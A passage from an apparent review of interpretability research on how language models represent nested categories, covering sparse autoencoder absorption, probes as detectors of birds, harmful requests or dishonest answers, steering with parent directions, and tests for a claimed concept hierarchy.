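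People's choices can change even when the weights don't. In the tomato and milk example, replacing the table with wine reversed the preferred pair while every value stayed the same. To detect a change in weights, researchers need to keep the objects fixed and change only the task.

Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, did something similar with 23 language models. They placed about 1,000 words in a neutral prompt and in five others that directed attention to a word's category, its sensory properties, a typical situation, the feelings it evokes or general knowledge about it. For each word w and prompt τ, they subtracted the vector in the neutral prompt τ₀ from the vector in the new one:

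shift(w, τ) = r(w, τ) − r(w, τ₀)

Each prompt shifted different words by different vectors. The direction along which the shifts varied most accounted for only 7 to 15 percent of their variation. Words with many close neighbours in meaning tended to move less (correlations of −0.22 to −0.32), and concrete words tended to move in directions closer to the average (−0.21 to −0.41). Both correlations were modest.

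Different models shifted words in related ways. Hu and colleagues found which words moved alike in one model, then used that pattern to predict how held-out words would move in another. These predictions were clearly better than those made from shuffled patterns. Models that scored higher on a broad test of knowledge also shifted words more like the largest Qwen2.5 model tested (a correlation of 0.78). The number of parameters predicted this similarity less well.

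Hu and colleagues found that different words move differently, and reweighting would produce this pattern. Suppose a prompt about sensory properties doubles the weight on a colour axis and halves the weight on an axis for kind. A strawberry at 1 for kind and 3 for colour moves by −0.5 and +3. A lorry at 3 for kind and 1 for colour moves by −1.5 and +1, so the same reweighting shifts the two words in different directions. But a prompt could also produce varied shifts by adding new information about each word, such as the taste of a strawberry, without changing any existing weights.

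The two explanations lead to different predictions. If a prompt only reweights existing axes, a single set of weights should predict every word's shift from its vector in the neutral prompt. Researchers could fit those weights to most of the words and test them on the rest. Hu and colleagues did not run this test or compare the shifts with human judgments, so their results show that context changes concepts in structured ways, but not that models reweight distinctions as people do. To compare models with people, researchers could ask people to make odd-one-out choices about the same objects under matching instructions, such as "think about their category" and "think about how they look".

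## What do these findings change in how model internals are read?

People usually inspect a model for a practical reason, such as detecting harmful requests, changing its answers or finding the cause of an error. Nested categories complicate these tasks because a latent that seems to represent *bird* may cover all birds, only some of them, or birds mixed with something else.

### Choosing the size of a sparse autoencoder

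Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested researchers' earlier hope that a large enough SAE would give a definitive list of a model's concepts. They examined whether SAEs find units that are unique, complete and impossible to divide further. They took eight SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents, all trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small, and added latents from larger SAEs to smaller ones. An added latent that improved the reconstruction carried information the smaller SAE lacked, while one that made it worse duplicated information the smaller SAE already had.

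The smaller sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were incomplete. For example, the SAE with 1,536 latents had a latent for the phrase "make sure", but the SAE with 768 had no close match. On text that activated this latent, the smaller SAE's error rose by 0.59, about twice as much as the larger one's.

The larger SAEs had a different problem, because many of their latents combined simpler concepts. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six latents needs two of them to describe a blue square. An SAE with nine can give each combination its own latent and describe the blue square with one, which the sparsity penalty favours. To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions of a large SAE's latents. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, German and words starting with a capital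 E. Overall, the second SAE explained only 55 percent of the variance in the directions.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, dispute the conclusion that no stable set of units exists. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70 percent of the directions in the SAE with 4,096 latents had a close match in every larger one. Some parent latents that stopped firing on a subcategory as SAEs grew also fired on it again in larger ones. A latent for words starting with *a* was active on 96 percent of words starting with *ab* in the smallest SAE, 24 percent in one with 2,048 latents and 95 percent in the largest. The dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs were allowed as many active latents as the largest, so the limit on active latents seems to matter more than size alone.

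Even in this theory, the directions for nested categories are not unique. Let p again be the vector for *bird* and c the refinement for *robin*. An SAE can represent a robin as p + c or as 2p + (c − p). The *bird* and *robin* latents are active on the same inputs either way, but in the second version the *robin* direction points partly away from *bird*. The *robin* latents of two SAEs can therefore be active on the same texts even though adding their directions to the model would have different effects.

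Leask and colleagues recommend trying several SAE sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. Someone studying how a model separates birds from fish may want a smaller SAE than someone studying how it separates one kind of finch from another. If a category appears at only one size, a researcher should not treat it as a basic unit of the model.

### A detector that misses robins

Suppose a researcher uses a *bird* latent to find texts about birds. Of 1,000 such texts, 300 are about robins, and the *robin* latent has fully absorbed the *bird* direction. The *bird* latent's activation is then zero on all 300, so its recall, the share of relevant texts it finds, is at most 70 percent, and lowering the detection threshold doesn't help.

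The average doesn't show that recall is 0 percent for robins and may be 100 percent for every other bird. It also depends on what share of the texts are about robins. If 50 of the 1,000 test texts were about robins, recall could be 95 percent. If robins then made up 600 of every 1,000 relevant texts once the detector was in use, recall would fall to 40 percent.

In the experiment by Peng and colleagues, the *a* latent in the SAE with 2,048 latents was active on every *ah* word but on only 24 percent of *ab* words, 34 percent of *ap* words and 39 percent of *as* words. Researchers should therefore report recall for each subcategory. If a detector misses one, they can add that subcategory's own latent, but they have to know about the gap first.

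Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, looked for such gaps in many latents at once. They had a language model write new texts resembling those that activated a latent, then checked whether the new texts activated it too. Of 1,347 latents that scored well on a standard test of interpretability, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new texts. Average activation rates were 92 to 94 percent in SAEs with about 65,000 latents and 85 to 87 percent in SAEs with about a million.

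In the SAEs examined in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026), latents that absorbed a first letter accounted for 50 to 71 percent of the main latent's misses, so absorption does not explain every miss. Absorption can also occur between overlapping categories when neither contains the other. For example, a latent for words with *s* near the start was inactive on *stasis*, where a latent for *st* anywhere in a word was active instead.

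### Probes and latents as detectors

A supervised probe can avoid the gap, because the model's vector for a robin still contains the *bird* direction. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared probes on SAE latents with ordinary probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, using Gemma-2-9B. It tested whether adding SAE probes to a set of ordinary methods would help a researcher who, for each task, picks the method that does best on validation data and then applies it to new data.

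With plenty of data, this procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. SAE probes gave no average improvement when examples were few, classes were unequal in size or some labels were wrong. They also often did worse when the test data differed from the training data. One latent identified the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC on French translations was 0.64. (AUC is the probability that a detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) As with the robins, the misses fell in one kind of case, but absorption may not be the cause here.

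At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported similar results in 2025 for detecting harmful intent in requests to a chat model. They tested the detectors on new data, including tricks for getting around the model's safeguards that were not in the training data. An ordinary linear probe scored 0.999. No single latent could fit even the training examples. Combinations of about 20 latents could, but they did worse than the linear probe on the new data. A probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction scored about 0.05 lower than the ordinary one on the new data, so the SAE had discarded some relevant information. Harmful requests come in many kinds, and the SAE may have spread the category over many narrow latents, which would explain these results. Smith and colleagues note that the model may also have no single concept of harmful intent.

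The interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected in a comment on that report that even a perfect SAE might not help a probe generalise, so the test is weak evidence of how well SAEs decompose a model's vectors. He thinks a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the latents, for example to exclude irrelevant ones. A co-author of the report replied that the size of the gap still counts against SAEs, since a good decomposition should have performed nearly as well as the linear probe.

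SAEs did help find errors in the data. Smith and colleagues noticed a latent for question marks among their best detectors and realised that only their harmless examples contained questions. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent for ungrammatical text that did considerably better than an ordinary probe on sentences with wrong labels. But an ordinary probe also pointed them to the wrong labels, so SAEs were not essential to finding them.

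More recent work has not reversed the overall picture. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a linear probe predicted one kind of measurement error with an AUC of 0.925, while no single latent passed the tests. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, points out that favourable and unfavourable studies used different models, inputs and baselines. It recommends comparisons that keep the model, layer, data and tuning effort the same.

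Probes need labelled examples, though perhaps not many positive ones. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes on one to ten positive examples to detect spam and dishonest answers. Adding hundreds or thousands of negative examples raised the best probes' AUC by about 0.05 on average, compared with using equal numbers of positive and negative examples.

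A handful of positive examples may still cover too few subcategories. Suppose every bird's vector is p plus a refinement for its species, where p and the refinements all have length 1 and are mutually perpendicular, and non-birds are perpendicular to all of them. If a probe uses the average bird vector as its direction and the only training bird is the gull, gulls score 2, robins 1 and non-birds 0. A threshold halfway between gulls and non-birds is then 1, exactly the robins' score. With ten species in equal numbers, none of them robins, the training birds score 1.1 and the threshold falls to 0.55, while robins still score 1 and are now well above it. The improvement comes from the variety of species, since adding a thousand more gulls to the first training set would leave robins at the threshold.

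### Steering with a parent direction

Someone who adds a *bird* direction to a model's state may want more talk of birds without favouring any species. Whether this works depends on the direction. Suppose SAE's *bird* latent has the direction

0.9p + 0.3r + 0.1g

where r and g are the refinements for *robin* and *gull*. If the output vectors for the two words are p + r and p + g, adding five times this direction raises the score of *robin* by 6 and the score of *gull* by 5. Both birds become more likely relative to other words, but the odds of a robin against a gull also rise by a factor of 2.7. If they started out equally likely, the robin now has 73 percent of their combined probability.

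Real latents can contain uneven mixtures of this kind. In Peng and colleagues' smallest SAE, the direction for *a* words contained 0.11 of the direction for *as* words but only 0.02 of that for *ah* words. They did not test what adding the *a* direction would do. Park and colleagues fitted their category vectors in Gemma to avoid this effect, but the odds between individual mammals and reptiles still shifted.

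To check for a shift, researchers can choose prompts that several children could plausibly complete and record each child's probability before and after adding the direction. For child i, the shift in balance is

shift(i) = change in log P(i) − average change in log P over all the children

In the example, the shifts are +0.5 for the robin and −0.5 for the gull. A clean parent direction would give values near zero for every child. The average shift is always zero, so researchers need to look at the individual values. They should repeat the test at several strengths, because later layers may respond unevenly to a large change. They should also compare the result with random directions of the same length. Testing properties as well as names helps, since a model might name all birds equally often and still describe them all as robins.

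If the children do shift, researchers can estimate the differences between the children's vectors and remove the part of the parent direction that lies along them. They should then test the corrected direction on children they didn't use for the correction.

SAEs have performed poorly as detectors, but they may still work well for steering, where *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that they can outperform simple baselines.

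### Large activations and large effects

Researchers often look for important latents by ranking them by how much their average activation differs between two sets of texts. This favours latents with large activations. Suppose one latent averages 20 on texts about birds and 18 on other texts, with wide variation in both, while another is always 0.5 on texts about birds and 0 on others. The first has the larger difference, 2 against 0.5, but only the second separates the texts perfectly. Tyagi and Heimersheim acknowledge this weakness in their selection method and suggest dividing each latent's difference by its average activation.

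Better scaling does not remove misleading patterns in the data. When Kantamneni and colleagues compared human text with ChatGPT text, one latent separated the two with an AUC of 0.82, although it responded mainly to punctuation. In their dataset, ChatGPT texts ended in a full stop more often, and human texts ended in a space more often. The latent's score mainly reflects this difference and is not evidence that the model distinguishes human from machine writing.

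Ranking features by variance can also mislead, because networks can give equally important features very different shares of the variance in their representations. Interventions measure a feature's effect on the output directly. Researchers choose an output, such as the odds of *feathers* against *gills*, set one latent at a time to zero, and rank the latents by how much the odds change. Chanin and colleagues used this method to find that the latent for *short* carried the word's first letter.

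Testing every latent takes a long time, so researchers often estimate each latent's effect by multiplying the change in its activation by the output's sensitivity to it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) applies this ranking to pairs of original and altered inputs. Only about 10,700 to 31,100 latents per example received a score, because the others had the same activation on both inputs. The study drew its control latents from those with a score on at least one example, because most latents were inactive and a random sample would have been too easy a comparison.

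Ranking latents by the effect of removing each one can miss important ones. If a *robin* latent and a *beak* latent are each enough to produce the answer *feathers*, removing either one alone changes nothing, so both rank at the bottom. Removing them together would reveal their effect. The ranking also applies only to the chosen output, so a latent that matters for *feathers* may have no effect on how the model spells *robin*.

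### Testing a claimed hierarchy

Suppose someone claims that one layer of a language model sorts twelve kinds of animal into birds, fish and mammals, with four kinds in each group and *animal* above them all. Each step below rules out a different mistake.

1. Hold out whole branches. Researchers estimate the *animal* direction from birds and mammals, fix the layer and all other settings, and only then test it on fish. Without this step, they could mistake a direction that fits a particular list of words for one that represents the category.

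2. Shuffle the labels, and estimate parents and children from separate words. Separate words prevent the overlap between two lists from passing for geometry, as it did in the first tests on Gemma. Shuffling words across all the categories shows whether the categories are more than arbitrary lists. To test the nesting itself, researchers should keep the twelve kinds intact and shuffle only which group each belongs to. Otherwise they could mistake twelve separate clusters for a hierarchy. There are 5,775 ways to divide twelve kinds into three groups of four, which is enough for a meaningful comparison. With four kinds in two pairs there are only three, so the right grouping would come out on top a third of the time by chance.

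3. Repeat the analysis on an untrained copy of the network. Names such as *blackbird* and *bluebird* may share a token, which could make their vectors similar before any training. This step prevents researchers from crediting training with structure that comes from the input or the architecture. If the claim rests on an SAE, they also need a random baseline for the SAE, because good reconstruction does not show that it found the right features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) report in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* that three of four SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features in artificial data while explaining about 71 percent of the variance.

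4. Build word vectors from co-occurrence counts, ideally from the model's own training text, and analyse them in the same way. If they show an equally clear hierarchy, the model's hierarchy may still be real, but it is not evidence of a special mechanism for handling categories. A fair comparison uses the same words and vectors of the same length.

5. Intervene on the parent. Changing *bird* to *fish* should change the model's answers about breathing and body covering for all four kinds of bird, including kinds that played no part in estimating the directions. It should not change answers about unrelated matters, and a random change of equal size should not have the same effect. This guards against concluding that the model uses a category merely because a probe can read it. Researchers should also check that the altered vectors resemble ones that ordinary text produces, or they may be measuring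 a route that the model never normally takes.

6. Ask people to judge the categories without telling them where each one came from. Researchers who pick and name their own examples can easily see a sensible family where others would not. Tian and colleagues offer a useful model for this step. About 60 percent of the items their judges saw were the ones under test. The rest were controls, half of them genuine matches and half unrelated texts. For a hierarchy, the controls could be families from WordNet and families of randomly chosen latents. The judges should say whether each child is a kind of its parent or merely related to it, which would separate robins under *bird* from eggs under *chicken*. Researchers should report how far the judges disagree as well as the majority view, because people themselves are divided over cases such as whether a car seat is a chair.
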